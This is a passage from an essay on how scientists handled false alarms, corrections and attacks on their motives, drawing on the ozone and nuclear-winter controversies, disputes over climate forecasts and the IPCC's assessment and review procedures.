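Sagan admitted his error about the oil fires in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995), in a passage listing several of his scientific mistakes. He recalled that it had been pitch black at noon around the Persian Gulf and temperatures had dropped by 4 to 6 °C, but acknowledged that little smoke had reached the stratosphere and that Asia had been spared. The correction was good because it separated what he had got right from what he had got wrong and explained the difference. But it came four years late and in a book, whereas he had given the warning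 on national television. Singer's account covers the oil fires and a cordial letter from Sagan in 1996, but leaves out the admission.

Peter Wadhams, a Cambridge oceanographer, handled a failed prediction less well. In 2012 he said that the Arctic's summer sea ice would collapse by 2015 or 2016. A few weeks before the ice reached its lowest extent in September 2016, he moved the date to 2017 or 2018, much like Crichton's man with the placard. The ice that September still covered about 4.1 million square kilometres, and scientists usually call the ocean ice-free when less than 1 million remain.

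Wadhams had some reason to distrust the standard models. As Brysse and colleagues recount, the ice retreated in 2007 much faster than any model in the IPCC's latest report had simulated, and it set another record low in 2012. Wadhams extrapolated the recent steep decline in ice volume, which implied that it would soon reach zero. Many colleagues objected at the time that a few bad years were a weak basis for this extrapolation. The IPCC's 2013 report expected a nearly ice-free September before the middle of the century if emissions stayed very high. That forecast may still prove wrong, but it did not tie the credibility of climate science to the weather in one particular summer.

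The IPCC's temperature forecasts show how an error can pass without a scandal. Its first report, in 1990, projected more warming than followed. Its next three, taken together, were in line with observations, according to a 2008 comparison by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. that Brysse and colleagues cite. Pielke wanted scientists to keep checking their old projections against events. The IPCC had given a range for a gradual change, so newspapers had no particular day on which to report that it had failed.

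### How much false alarms cost

Researchers have studied false alarms mainly in weather forecasting, where warnings are frequent and people soon learn the outcome. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) asked volunteers to decide night after night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost much more. A computer gave advice, and some groups received more false alarms than others. People made worse decisions when the rate of false alarms was very high, and also when it was very low. Slightly reducing the rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast improved people's decisions and made them more willing to take the advice.

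Outside the laboratory, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared parts of the United States where different proportions of tornado warnings had been false alarms. They estimated that a tornado killed 12 to 29 percent more people where that proportion was one standard deviation higher. This is better evidence that false alarms do real harm, though other differences between the places may explain part of the increase. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings at the time were false alarms, and many people still took shelter.

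These findings apply only loosely to warnings about the planet. People can learn how reliable tornado warnings are by hearing many of them and seeing how each turns out, but they can't do that with nuclear winter. They are more likely to judge such a warning by lumping it with other predictions of doom, including those by activists and politicians.

*Apocalypse now?* (2021), by David Rode and Paul Fischbeck, found 79 dated forecasts of climate catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970. The dates of 48 had already passed without the predicted disaster. Rode and Fischbeck were troubled both by these failures and by how many forecasters had admitted no uncertainty about the date. The count supports the critics on dated forecasts of catastrophe, which have a very poor record. But it is weak evidence of whether climate scientists exaggerate in general. Rode and Fischbeck looked for extreme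 forecasts, so one of 0.2 °C of warming per decade would not have qualified, and they included forecasts by people who were not scientists.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner (2013) examined 88 cases in which critics had accused regulators of acting on a false alarm about health or the environment. They judged only four to be genuine false alarms. One was the 1976 American vaccination campaign against a swine flu epidemic that never came. In many of the others, the risk was real or scientists were still arguing about it.

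That result should make people cautious about lists of discredited scares. The false-alarm rate of 4 or 5 percent can't be generalized to all warnings, because the sample consisted of alleged mistakes and excluded alarms on which regulators never acted. The European Environment Agency published the review in a volume on the consequences of ignoring early warnings, and less sympathetic judges might have found more than four false alarms, though they would have to find many more to justify the critics' use of the list.

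### Corrections that kept trust

Nobody surveyed trust before and after Rowland's mistake or Sagan's, so any comparison must rely on how people behaved afterwards. Rowland corrected himself within two months, while the Academy was still preparing its report, and other chemists could check the reaction themselves. The mistake gained his opponents a delay, but his standing eventually recovered. Later measurements helped by confirming his main claim, an advantage the nuclear winter scientists never had.

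Thompson and Schneider explained which conclusions they had abandoned and which they had kept, and scientists continued to discuss their version. They were less successful with the public because the phrase "nuclear autumn" was easier to remember than the warning about failed harvests. A scientist who lowers an estimate should therefore state the remaining danger in the same sentence as the new number, in words that make sense on their own.

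Where a correction appears also matters. Sagan's admission was candid, but readers had to buy his book to find it, while his critics could sum up the failed Kuwait prediction in a line. The Los Alamos team's concession about the firestorm has the same weakness, since people will go on citing the more confident 2018 paper. In both cases the scientists could have published the correction where people had read the original claim.

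NASA could have prepared for a correction by saying in its February announcement that a hole would form only if the cold lasted into March. It could then have withdrawn the warning when the air began to warm. Weather forecasters withdraw warnings whenever a hurricane turns out to sea, and people don't usually accuse them of prophecy.

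## Answering attacks on motives

Correcting a number can satisfy people who suspect an honest mistake, but it won't satisfy those who think the scientist is lying. Critics accused Rowland of working for the KGB, Sagan of presenting advocacy for disarmament as physics, and the climate scientist Ben Santer of corrupting a United Nations report. A scientist accused of bad faith can stay silent, expose the accuser's interests, rebut the factual claims point by point, or concede whatever is true. Only the last two address the evidence for the danger.

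### Spies and volcanoes

The chemical industry first answered Rowland and Molina by asking for time. In 1975 DuPont, the world's largest maker of CFCs, argued in a full-page advertisement that more facts were needed "before a valuable industry is hypothesized out of existence". A senior DuPont official soon called the theory "pure science fiction", according to *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, a tribute to Rowland by the environmental campaign group EIA.

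The trade journal *Aerosol Age* went further and, according to EIA, implied that the two chemists were KGB agents. The *New York Times* obituary of Rowland, quoted by the Environmental Defense Fund, says the journal accused them outright. The charge contained no measurement to dispute, and people cannot prove that they are not spies. Silence is a sensible reply to such an accusation, because a denial would mostly spread it to people who had not read *Aerosol Age*.

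DuPont's demand for facts was different because Rowland could meet it. Cicerone, Molina and Blake (2012) wrote in *Retrospective. F. Sherwood Rowland (1927-2012)* that he searched the atmospheric records for the decline he had predicted and "showed his data", which left opponents few easy ways to discredit him. They thought it extremely important that Rowland and Molina, rather than a critic, had introduced the chlorine nitrate problem. The three were Rowland's friends and collaborators, and Brooks credits defenders of CFCs with the idea, but in both accounts Rowland announced the problem himself.

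By the early 1990s critics were combining attacks on motives with a claim that volcanoes had caused the ozone hole. The radio host Rush Limbaugh called the ozone theory a hoax, and *Omni*, a magazine with a circulation of more than a million, ran an article presenting ozone research as a politically motivated scam, according to *The ozone backlash*, a 1993 article in *Science*. Rowland's audiences began asking him, sometimes angrily, whether volcanoes were to blame.

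He addressed the question in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science on 14 February 1993. As Meadows summarised it, scientists had measured ozone over Antarctica since 1956 and found no hole until about 1975, and its later growth matched no pattern of eruptions. The great eruptions of El Chichón in 1982 and Pinatubo in 1991 had added only a little chlorine to the stratosphere.

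Rowland also traced where the volcano figures had come from. A geologist had noticed that glassy lumps in the ash of an Alaskan volcano held twice as much chlorine as the ash itself, and guessed from this how much chlorine had escaped. The guess then passed from writer to writer:

| Who | Volcano | Chlorine released |
|---|---|---|
| Geologist, 1980 | Augustine, Alaska, 1976 | About 100,000 tons, as a hypothesis |
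| Same geologist | A Californian eruption 700,000 years ago | 289 million tons, scaled up from the first guess |
| Dixy Lee Ray | Augustine, 1976 | 289 million tons, as fact |
| Rush Limbaugh | Pinatubo, 1991 | Over 1,000 times all the CFCs ever made |

Ray had applied the Californian figure to the Alaskan volcano, a figure about 2,900 times larger than the geologist's guess for that volcano. Limbaugh cited Ray's book as his source. The claim had reached Ray from the geologist through R. A. Maduro, who wrote for the political extremist Lyndon LaRouche and claimed that DuPont had invented the scare to sell substitutes.

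Rowland's rebuttal was strong because he did not have to show that Ray or Limbaugh was dishonest. Anyone could see that a figure for one volcano had been applied to another. He did remark on people who were "badly wrong in full voice" and had a considerable following.

The drawback is that this kind of answer is slow. Rowland had to give the history of a claim that Limbaugh had made in one sentence, and he doubted that his message would catch up with it. In the lecture, quoted by the Government Accountability Project, an American whistleblowers' organisation, he worried about a public with "no way to distinguish between the competing claims of apparent experts". Ray published more wrong figures on volcanoes that same year, according to *Betrayal of Science and Reason*, a book by Paul and Anne Ehrlich.

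### The 1995 hearing

The backlash reached Congress after the Republicans won the House of Representatives in 1994. Dana Rohrabacher, the new chairman of its energy and environment subcommittee, promised to look into "charges that political pressure was put on people to make scientific statements", according to the Los Angeles Times' *O.C. House Leaders Target 'Phony Science'* (1995). He held a hearing on ozone on 20 September 1995. Tom DeLay, the majority whip, had a one-sentence bill to repeal the ozone section of the Clean Air Act, and John Doolittle had a bill to delay the CFC ban until 2000.

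DeLay, Doolittle and Rohrabacher claimed that the United States had brought the ban forward because of NASA's 1992 Arctic warning, which they considered a scare tactic. Reason magazine had already suggested that NASA timed the warning to help its budget request, and quoted Melvyn Shapiro of NOAA as saying, "This is about money". The timing is weak evidence of a budget motive. Presidents send Congress a budget around the start of February, when the chemistry that destroys Arctic ozone is also getting under way, so an honest warning would fall in budget season too.

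Robert Watson, a White House science official who co-chaired the international ozone assessment, replied that hundreds of scientists, including some former sceptics, had written or reviewed the assessments. He also said that NASA's press release had not been wrong, according to AIP's *Representatives Question Science Behind CFC Phaseout* (1995). The release's wording was accurate, but first admitting that no hole had formed would not have weakened his reply.

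The most effective rebuttals were specific. When Fred Singer complained that the assessments ignored his work, Daniel Albritton of NOAA pointed out that the 1994 assessment had cited Singer's only recent refereed paper, a brief comment in *Science*. *Junk science on ozone* (Quiggin, 2003) includes the chemist Robert Parson's account of the exchange. Asked why he seemed not to know the scientific literature, Doolittle said he would not get involved in "peer-review mumbo-jumbo".

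Kevin Fay, who spoke for an alliance of 250 companies that made or used CFCs, did the most damage to the sceptics' case. He said that in 1980 the industry had expected research to disprove the theory, but that it changed its view after taking part in the 1986 assessment. By 1995 the companies had invested in substitutes, so Fay's testimony did not go against their interests. But they had accepted the finding before the ban, when it still threatened their main product. The manufacturers' agreement, after they had checked the evidence, makes it hard to argue that environmentalists invented the danger.

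This kind of evidence could not settle one accusation. Sallie Baliunas, an astrophysicist at the George C. Marshall Institute, a Washington think tank, testified that she had been discouraged from research that might contradict the accepted theory. Parson notes that she had never published a refereed paper on stratospheric ozone. That bears on her expertise, but only an inquiry into what people had said to her could show whether anyone had pressured her.

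Rowland, Molina and Crutzen won the Nobel Prize three weeks later, and Parson says the backlash "pretty much died that day". The prize added no data, but it probably gave politicians a convenient moment to drop a cause that industry had already abandoned.

### Seitz's attack on nuclear winter

Russell Seitz, a visiting scholar at Harvard, was a better-informed accuser of the nuclear winter scientists. His article *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, published in the *Wall Street Journal* on 5 November 1986, declared the theory dead and blamed a lack of scientific integrity. He alleged that peace activists had wanted something frightening and that Sagan had supplied it. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown*, on Seitz's blog, reprints the article.

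Some of Seitz's complaints could be checked. He wrote that the TTAPS paper in *Science* cited 136 pages of supporting data as "in preparation", and that they had still not appeared. He also accused Sagan of quoting, in *Foreign Affairs*, a sentence from the companion paper in *Science* that called mass extinction "likely" but was not in the published version. Whatever Seitz's politics, only publishing the data and correcting the quotation would have answered these complaints.

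He compared the theory to 40 coin tosses all coming up heads, and said the odds approached those of being dealt a royal flush. Forty heads in a row is about 1.7 million times less likely than a royal flush. The comparison is also misleading because a coin toss is either right or wrong, while an estimate of smoke can be 30 percent too high and still give a roughly correct temperature.

Keeping silent hurt both sides. Seitz wrote that Sagan had repeatedly refused to release the transcript of the April 1983 review meeting, which the organisers had closed to the press to avoid sensationalism. That reason no longer applied once the results were public, and the refusal left Seitz free to tell readers what the reviewers had said. Among the critics, the physicist Freeman Dyson privately thought the TTAPS paper atrocious but despaired of correcting the record in public. "Who wants to be accused of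 being in favor of nuclear war?" he asked. Fear of having his motives attacked kept a capable reviewer out of the public debate when he could have been most useful.

By January 1990 the TTAPS team had lowered its estimate of summer cooling in the northern middle latitudes from 15–25 °C to 10–20 °C. Turco told the *New York Times* that he had never believed nuclear winter alone would wipe out humanity, and attributed that speculation to "others, including Carl Sagan". Schneider, long a critic of the extreme version, said he no longer had a major problem with the team's numbers.

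Turco was less generous to Seitz and to George Rathjens, whom he called nonspecialists with "political axes to grind". This was a poor reply, particularly to Rathjens, who chaired the Council for a Livable World, an arms-control group. Rathjens had put another researcher's lower smoke estimates into a standard model and got about 9 °C of cooling. Turco needed to explain why those estimates were too low. He also had a policy to promote, since he and Sagan were about to publish a book calling for the superpowers to keep only a few hundred warheads each.

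### Schneider's last sentence and Santer's chapter

In October 1989 *Discover* magazine published a remark by Schneider that critics still use against climate scientists. He said that scientists must tell the whole truth, including every doubt, but that as human beings they also want to prevent harm. To do that, he said, they need publicity, which pushes them to offer "scary scenarios" and say little about their doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" and said that each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, adding, "I hope that means being both."

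The *Detroit News* soon quoted the passage without its last sentence, which made a description of a temptation look like advice to give in to it. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon published a version in the American Physical Society's newsletter that also falsely had Schneider telling scientists to consider stretching the truth. Schneider replied in both publications. He supplied the missing sentence, rejected the idea that the end justifies the means, and recommended using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty and explaining the caveats in longer articles and books.

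Schneider's reply corrected the misquotation, but a critic who quotes the whole passage can still object that honesty should not be balanced against effectiveness. He worded that point badly. His conduct is better evidence of what he meant, because three years before the interview he had published a milder estimate of nuclear winter, which gave the press a less frightening scenario.

The accusation against Santer was more serious because it concerned something he had done. He was lead author of the chapter on the causes of climate change in the IPCC's 1995 report, which concluded that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences and a founder of the Marshall Institute, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that he had never witnessed a more disturbing corruption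 of peer review. He said someone had changed or deleted more than 15 passages, some of which had expressed doubt, after the scientists had accepted the text.

Ben Santer had changed the IPCC chapter, as Frederick Seitz charged in the *Wall Street Journal*, so he could not truthfully deny it, and silence would have looked like guilt. He and about 40 colleagues replied in a letter to the *Journal* that he had made the changes in response to comments from governments and scientists, as the IPCC's rules required, and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length. They added that Seitz had not asked any of them what had happened. The *Journal* shortened the letter and left out the co-signers' names, so the American Meteorological Society published the full version in its *Bulletin*.

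The reply was good because the scientists conceded that the text had been changed and explained why. But their explanation depended on drafts and rules that few readers of the *Journal* had seen. If the IPCC had published a list of the changes with the comment that prompted each one, a reporter could have checked the accusation in an afternoon.

### The Energy Department's report of 2025

On 29 July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a report by five researchers who doubted much of the mainstream view of climate change. The Environmental Protection Agency drew on it when proposing to withdraw its 2009 "endangerment finding", the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases. More than 85 scientists replied within the 30-day comment period with *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*, over 400 pages of criticism edited by Dessler and Kopp (2025). Kopp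 told The Guardian that the scientists had organised the review themselves once it was clear that the department would not arrange one (*Trump team's contentious climate report makes a mockery of science*, 2025).

Most of the review was rebuttal. For example, the department's authors had cited the US Corn Belt as evidence that climate models exaggerate warming. The reviewers replied that the region covers less than 1 percent of the planet, that changes in land use and natural variability had offset the warming there, and that across the Northern Hemisphere the models were as likely to underestimate warming as to overestimate it. They also found that nearly 11 percent of the report's citations were to its authors' own work, compared with an average of 2.4 percent in the IPCC's latest assessment of the physical science.

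The citation count suggests a narrow reading of the literature but doesn't show that any claim is false, so it falls between rebuttal and exposure of motives. Elsewhere the reviewers attacked the group's good faith. They wrote that the energy secretary appeared to have recruited the group to advance a view, and on Dessler and Kopp's website they compared its approach to the tobacco industry's. They also admitted that, working so fast, they had made "errors of our own".

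Two of the department's authors welcomed the review. Steven Koonin told The Japan Times (2025) that it looked like exactly the discussion he had hoped for. Judith Curry praised the reviewers for behaving like scientists but wrote that they had made no strong criticisms and that she would change none of the conclusions (*DOE Climate Assessment Report*, 2025). In the same post she said she had deleted several sentences on the sun's influence from a draft revision after reading similar comments that scientists had sent to the website Carbon Brief. Point-by-point criticism usually gets an opponent to change little more than details, as it did here.

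Roger Pielke Jr., whom Curry quotes, found strong and weak claims on both sides and complained that the reviewers "could not admit the many places" where the department's group was right. Dessler gave him grounds for this complaint by calling the report "a rats' nest of bad arguments" that raised no interesting questions. But Pielke overstated the case, since the reviewers agreed that there was no trend in the number of hurricanes reaching the American coast and called the report's passage on the recent temperature jump accurate.

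A legal challenge to the secrecy of the Energy Department's Climate Working Group succeeded. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued on 12 August 2025 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*). The department disbanded the group, and the government later stopped contesting the claim that it had broken transparency law (E&E News, *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*). On 30 January 2026, Judge William Young ruled that the department had acted unlawfully (Bloomberg Government, *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares*).

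The agency rescinded the endangerment finding two weeks after the judgment, although the National Academies had concluded that the finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had grown stronger. Challenges to the repeal were still before the courts in July, according to *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026), a post by a blogger who welcomed the repeal. Young's ruling concerned how the group had met and kept its records, so it could not settle whether anything in the report was wrong.

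### "Merchants of Doubt" and its critics

*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, makes the fullest case for exposing accusers. Oreskes summarises it in *From nuclear winter to climate change* (2015). Three physicists who had advised the government during the Cold War, Robert Jastrow, William Nierenberg and Frederick Seitz, founded the Marshall Institute in 1984 to defend Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield. They told journalists that scientists were divided over the shield and that dissenters deserved equal time. They then used the same method against nuclear winter and climate change. They and their allies, including Singer, also disputed the evidence on acid rain, ozone and second-hand smoke.

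Oreskes and Conway infer a common motive from this range of subjects. The dangers had little science in common, but each gave governments a reason to regulate business or, for nuclear winter, to rethink their weapons. Singer's work on tobacco is their clearest example. In 1993 he co-wrote a report, paid for by the Tobacco Institute, attacking the government's findings on second-hand smoke. He warned that without clear boundaries on regulation there was "essentially no limit to how much government can ultimately control our lives".

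Evidence about critics' funding and their positions on other issues helps people who can't judge the science themselves. An editor deciding how much space to give a critic of the ozone theory should want to know that the critic also disputes the evidence on smoking, and who paid for the critic's work. Such evidence also helps explain why some objections persisted despite the evidence against them.

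But Oreskes goes too far in writing that these debates "were not about the science". She lists nuclear winter with second-hand smoke and the ozone hole as threats that were all real, yet scientists with no stake in the missile shield disputed how severe a nuclear winter would be. The founders of the Marshall Institute had an obvious reason to dislike the theory, because if Sagan's threshold was right, a shield that stopped 9,000 of 10,000 warheads could still let through enough to cause a nuclear winter. But someone who dismissed every critic in 1985 for having such a motive would have kept believing the mistaken estimate that temperatures would fall to −23 °C.

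Attempts to expose critics can also target the wrong person. In October 1996 George Brown, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, published "Environmental Science under Siege: Fringe Science and the 104th Congress", a report on the previous year's hearings. It called one witness a fringe scientist. He protested in an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that his testimony on dioxin had quoted or paraphrased the government's own Science Advisory Board. If so, the label was wrong, and it gave him a complaint that was easier to explain than the toxicology.

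In a broader objection, an essay in Asterisk magazine argues that uncertainty used to be the main reason for cutting emissions, much as people insure a house without expecting a fire. It says that *Merchants of Doubt* taught advocates to treat talk of uncertainty as denial, and that they then exaggerated present harms and applied the word "denier" even to supporters of nuclear power. The essay's best example is William Nordhaus, the economist who championed a carbon tax and whose critics say his work has "enabled climate change denial and delay".

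The objection is a fair criticism of some of the book's readers but less so of its authors. Oreskes writes that reopening a debate is always legitimate when there are new data. The essay also doesn't show that the book caused the change, which could have come from the failure of climate treaties or the growing split between American political parties. Dessler and Kopp, who also made the comparison with tobacco, made an argument based on uncertainty too. They wrote that the Energy Department's approach to risk would also be an argument against buying insurance or keeping an army in peacetime.

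*Merchants of Doubt* lacks a quick way to tell an honest doubter from a hired one. Funding is a poor guide, since honest people take money from industry and ideologues often work for nothing. A better sign is how critics respond when the evidence goes against them. Singer had claimed that scientists recorded an Antarctic ozone hole in the 1950s, and that most stratospheric chlorine was probably natural. According to Parson, Singer later withdrew the first claim in a note to the web version of his article. He also accepted that measurements had refuted the second, but insisted that it had been the right conclusion in 1988.

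## Handing the claim to assessment panels

Kevin Fay, the CFC industry's spokesman, told Congress that the companies he represented had changed their view of the ozone theory after taking part in an international assessment. By then the theory no longer depended on Rowland and Molina. About 150 scientists had examined it as members of an assessment panel, a group of experts who review all the research on a question and report jointly. A critic who proved that Rowland was a zealot would still have had to answer the other scientists.

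Once an assessment panel takes up a warning, the scientist who first gave it loses control of it. The panel takes years, chooses its own wording and may decide that the danger is smaller than the original warning implied.

### The ozone assessments

By the early 1980s governments had so many conflicting reports on ozone that a delegate could quote whichever suited the national chemical industry. The US National Academy of Sciences kept revising its estimate of the eventual ozone loss, and British officials had issued less alarming reviews of their own. Robert Watson, then at NASA, organised a single joint assessment. Three American agencies, two United Nations bodies, the European Commission and the West German research ministry sponsored it, and scientists from 11 countries wrote it.

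*Atmospheric Ozone 1985* came out in three volumes early in 1986. It reported that the amounts of the two main CFCs in the air had nearly doubled in ten years, and that emissions at the 1980 rate could eventually destroy up to about 9 percent of the world's ozone. It contained little about the Antarctic hole, which the British team had reported when the assessment was almost finished. The experts had relied on models that left out the reactions on cloud particles, so their agreement did not rule out a shared mistake.

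The joint report was still useful to negotiators. Edward Parson, a policy scholar who wrote a history of the ozone treaty, argues that the report limited the scientific claims a government could make in its own interest. A delegate could keep opposing controls because of their cost, but could no longer offer a rival national estimate with comparable authority.

The Ozone Trends Panel had the narrower job of finding out whether ozone had already declined outside Antarctica. One satellite instrument showed a large loss, while ground stations showed much less. More than 100 scientists went back to the raw data and found that a plate used to calibrate the satellite instrument had darkened in space, which exaggerated the loss. But when they corrected the ground records station by station, the records showed a real decline of 1.7 to 3 percent between 1969 and 1986 over the latitudes that include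 most of the United States and Europe. The panel included Rowland and a DuPont scientist, Mack McFarland.

On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to three senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts in CFCs. The panel announced its results on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont said it would phase out CFCs.

The Montreal Protocol made such reviews permanent. It requires member governments to reconsider their controls at least every four years and to convene expert panels beforehand. Three panels now cover the science, the effects on health and the environment, and technology and economics. Engineers from the companies that used CFCs joined the technology panel. Parson gives them much of the credit for the speed of the phase-out, because people who met to judge whether an industry could manage without CFCs often worked out how to do it. Electronics makers,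 for example, found ways to avoid washing circuit boards with CFC solvents.

Governments can also tighten the limits on gases already covered without negotiating and ratifying a new treaty. In 1987 they agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. In 1990, after receiving the first set of panel reports, they agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Governments choose the limits but do not edit the scientists' summary.

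### How the IPCC writes a report

Climate scientists built a larger panel and gave governments more control over it. The IPCC does no research of its own. Its three working groups review the published work on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on ways to cut emissions. Each report goes through five stages:

1. Governments agree the outline. They did so for the three reports of the current, seventh assessment in Hangzhou in February 2025, according to the IPCC.
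2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the scientists who lead each working group choose among them. For the sixth assessment they picked 721 of 2,858 nominees. The IPCC does not pay them.
3. The authors write a first draft, which outside experts can register to review. The IPCC (2026) scheduled this stage for its next physical science report from 10 August to 2 October 2026.
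4. Experts and governments review a second draft. The authors must respond to every comment, and separate review editors check that they have. The physical science report of 2021 drew 78,007 comments over its review rounds.
5. Governments send comments on the final draft of the summary for policymakers, then meet the authors and approve it line by line.

Approval requires consensus, so one determined delegation can hold up a sentence for hours. But the authors are in the room and can refuse wording their chapters do not support. At the Madrid meeting in November 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted the finding that people were changing the climate. The draft had called the human influence "appreciable", and the meeting settled on "discernible". Frederick Seitz attacked Ben Santer over this finding the following summer.

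A government that has approved every sentence of a summary finds it awkward to call the summary propaganda later. But the approval process also lets delegates remove facts they dislike. In Berlin in 2014 they removed figures that sorted emissions by countries' income, because these might have suggested who should pay for cuts. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. Politicians do therefore edit the IPCC's summaries, but their edits in Madrid and Berlin made the summaries milder or less complete rather than more frightening.

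Governments also control the timetable, and have used it to bring the process close to a standstill. They met in Addis Ababa in October 2026 and failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on when to publish the next reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Varadhan (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal*, that the chair suspended the meeting after many delegates from small island states and the poorest countries had to leave.

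Some governments want all three reports in 2028, so that countries can use them in the second global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Others say the authors need until 2029 and that fitting science to a diplomatic calendar politicises it. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four schedules under discussion. All four would deliver the physical science report by May 2028 but neither of the others before July, when the technical phase of the stocktake will be over. The IPCC's secretariat told delegates to keep 1–3 December free for another attempt online. The dispute also extends to the panel's rules of procedure, according to IISD's *Amid Financial Pressures IPCC Unable to Find Common Ground on AR7 Timeline*.

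### Words with numbers attached

Calibrated language means using fixed words for degrees of probability or confidence. The IPCC adopted it across its reports in 2001, after Schneider and Richard Moss had drawn up guidance for the authors. The present scale is:

| Term | Probability that the statement is true |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
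| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap on purpose. A statement with a 97 percent chance of being true is also "likely", but authors should use the strongest term they can defend.

A second scale, from "very low" to "very high" confidence, covers findings for which authors cannot justify a probability. They judge how much good evidence there is and how far it agrees. They assign less confidence when plentiful evidence conflicts than when it is consistent.

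The fixed terms let readers follow a claim from one report to the next. In 2001 the IPCC judged it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years, and in 2007 it raised this to "very likely". In 2013 it called human influence "extremely likely", meaning at least 95 percent probable, to be the dominant cause of the warming since the mid-twentieth century. Newspapers had credited Hansen with 99 percent certainty about the cause 25 years earlier, in 1988. In 2021 the panel called it "unequivocal" that human influence had warmed the planet.

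The scale also makes it possible to check the panel's record as one would a weather forecaster's. If the panel makes 100 independent "likely" statements, roughly 66 or more should prove true, so as many as 34 could fail without showing that the panel was overconfident. If all 100 proved true, the panel would have been too cautious in calling them only "likely".

### The glacier, the emails and the review

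The IPCC's best-known mistake was in its 2007 report on impacts, where the chapter on Asia rated the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 as "very high" if warming continued at its current rate. No study had calculated this. The chapter took the claim from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 article in *New Scientist*. The date may also come partly from an older Russian estimate that glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink drastically by 2350.

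Simple arithmetic would have exposed the error. A glacier 100 metres thick would have to thin by about 3.6 metres a year to vanish between 2007 and 2035. Himalayan glaciers were thinning by less than a metre a year on average, and many are more than 100 metres thick.

The review process had partly worked. One reviewer noticed that the next sentence still gave the glaciers an area of 100,000 square kilometres in the year by which they were supposed to have disappeared. The Japanese government asked how certain the claim was. The authors did not properly follow up either comment, and the review editors let this pass. Calibrated language then made matters worse, because a probability term made a remark from a magazine look like the result of a calculation.

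The IPCC also responded poorly at first. When an Indian government paper questioned the alarm about the glaciers in late 2009, the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". On 20 January 2010 the IPCC conceded that the estimate was poorly substantiated and that the panel's standards of evidence had not been properly applied. By then the claim had been in print for nearly three years. It had never appeared in the summary for policymakers, which limited its influence on governments, but it had still misled readers who trusted the chapter.

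The concession came during a worse embarrassment, which began in November 2009, less than three weeks before a climate summit in Copenhagen, when someone published more than 1,000 emails stolen from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. In one from 1999, Phil Jones, the unit's director, wrote of using a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in the density of certain tree rings, which stopped following thermometer readings after about 1960. Jones had joined thermometer readings to the tree-ring curve for the cover of a WMO leaflet without explaining this in the leaflet.

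In a 2004 email, Jones promised to keep two papers out of the next IPCC report, "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is". The report cites both papers. Jones was one of a team of authors, and an inquiry led by Muir Russell, a retired civil servant, found that Jones had not abused his position. This is the best evidence from the affair that a panel limits what one partisan author can do.

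Russell's team did not doubt the scientists' honesty, but it called the leaflet's graph misleading and criticised the unit for repeatedly failing to be open. It also tested the charge that the unit had manipulated the temperature record. Using public data and its own program, the team reproduced the warming trend in about two days, which answered the charge better than vouching for Jones's character could have.

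In March 2010 the UN secretary-general and Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of the world's science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures. Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton, led the review. His committee reported in August that the process had been successful overall but that its management had not kept up with its size. It found that the impacts report expressed high confidence in some statements with little evidence behind them, and that other statements were too vague to refute.

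Over the next two years the IPCC adopted a procedure for correcting published errors, a conflict-of-interest policy, an executive committee, stricter guidance on uncertainty and a communications strategy. Remarkably, a 22-year-old body whose reports ran to thousands of pages had no error-correction procedure until then. Shapiro's committee had also proposed a chief executive to run the organisation, but the IPCC kept its existing post of secretary.

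The scandals seem to have reduced public trust somewhat. Gallup found in March 2010 that 48 percent of Americans thought the news exaggerated global warming, up from 41 percent a year earlier. A recession and a cold winter may explain part of the rise. Yet no government withdrew its approval of the IPCC's main findings, which were based on several temperature records and the work of many research groups. Critics could more easily use Sagan's error over Kuwait to discredit nuclear winter because he was the theory's best-known advocate.

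### One-off reviews of nuclear winter

Nuclear winter briefly received almost as much expert attention as ozone. The National Research Council committee advising the Defense Department took a 6,500-megaton war as its baseline and assumed 180 million tonnes of smoke, though it thought the true amount could be anywhere from 20 to 650 million. SCOPE's review, published from September 1985, was much larger. Sagan (1986), in *Long-Term Consequences of and Prospects for Recovery from Nuclear War*, described it as the work of hundreds of scientists from some 20 countries over three years.

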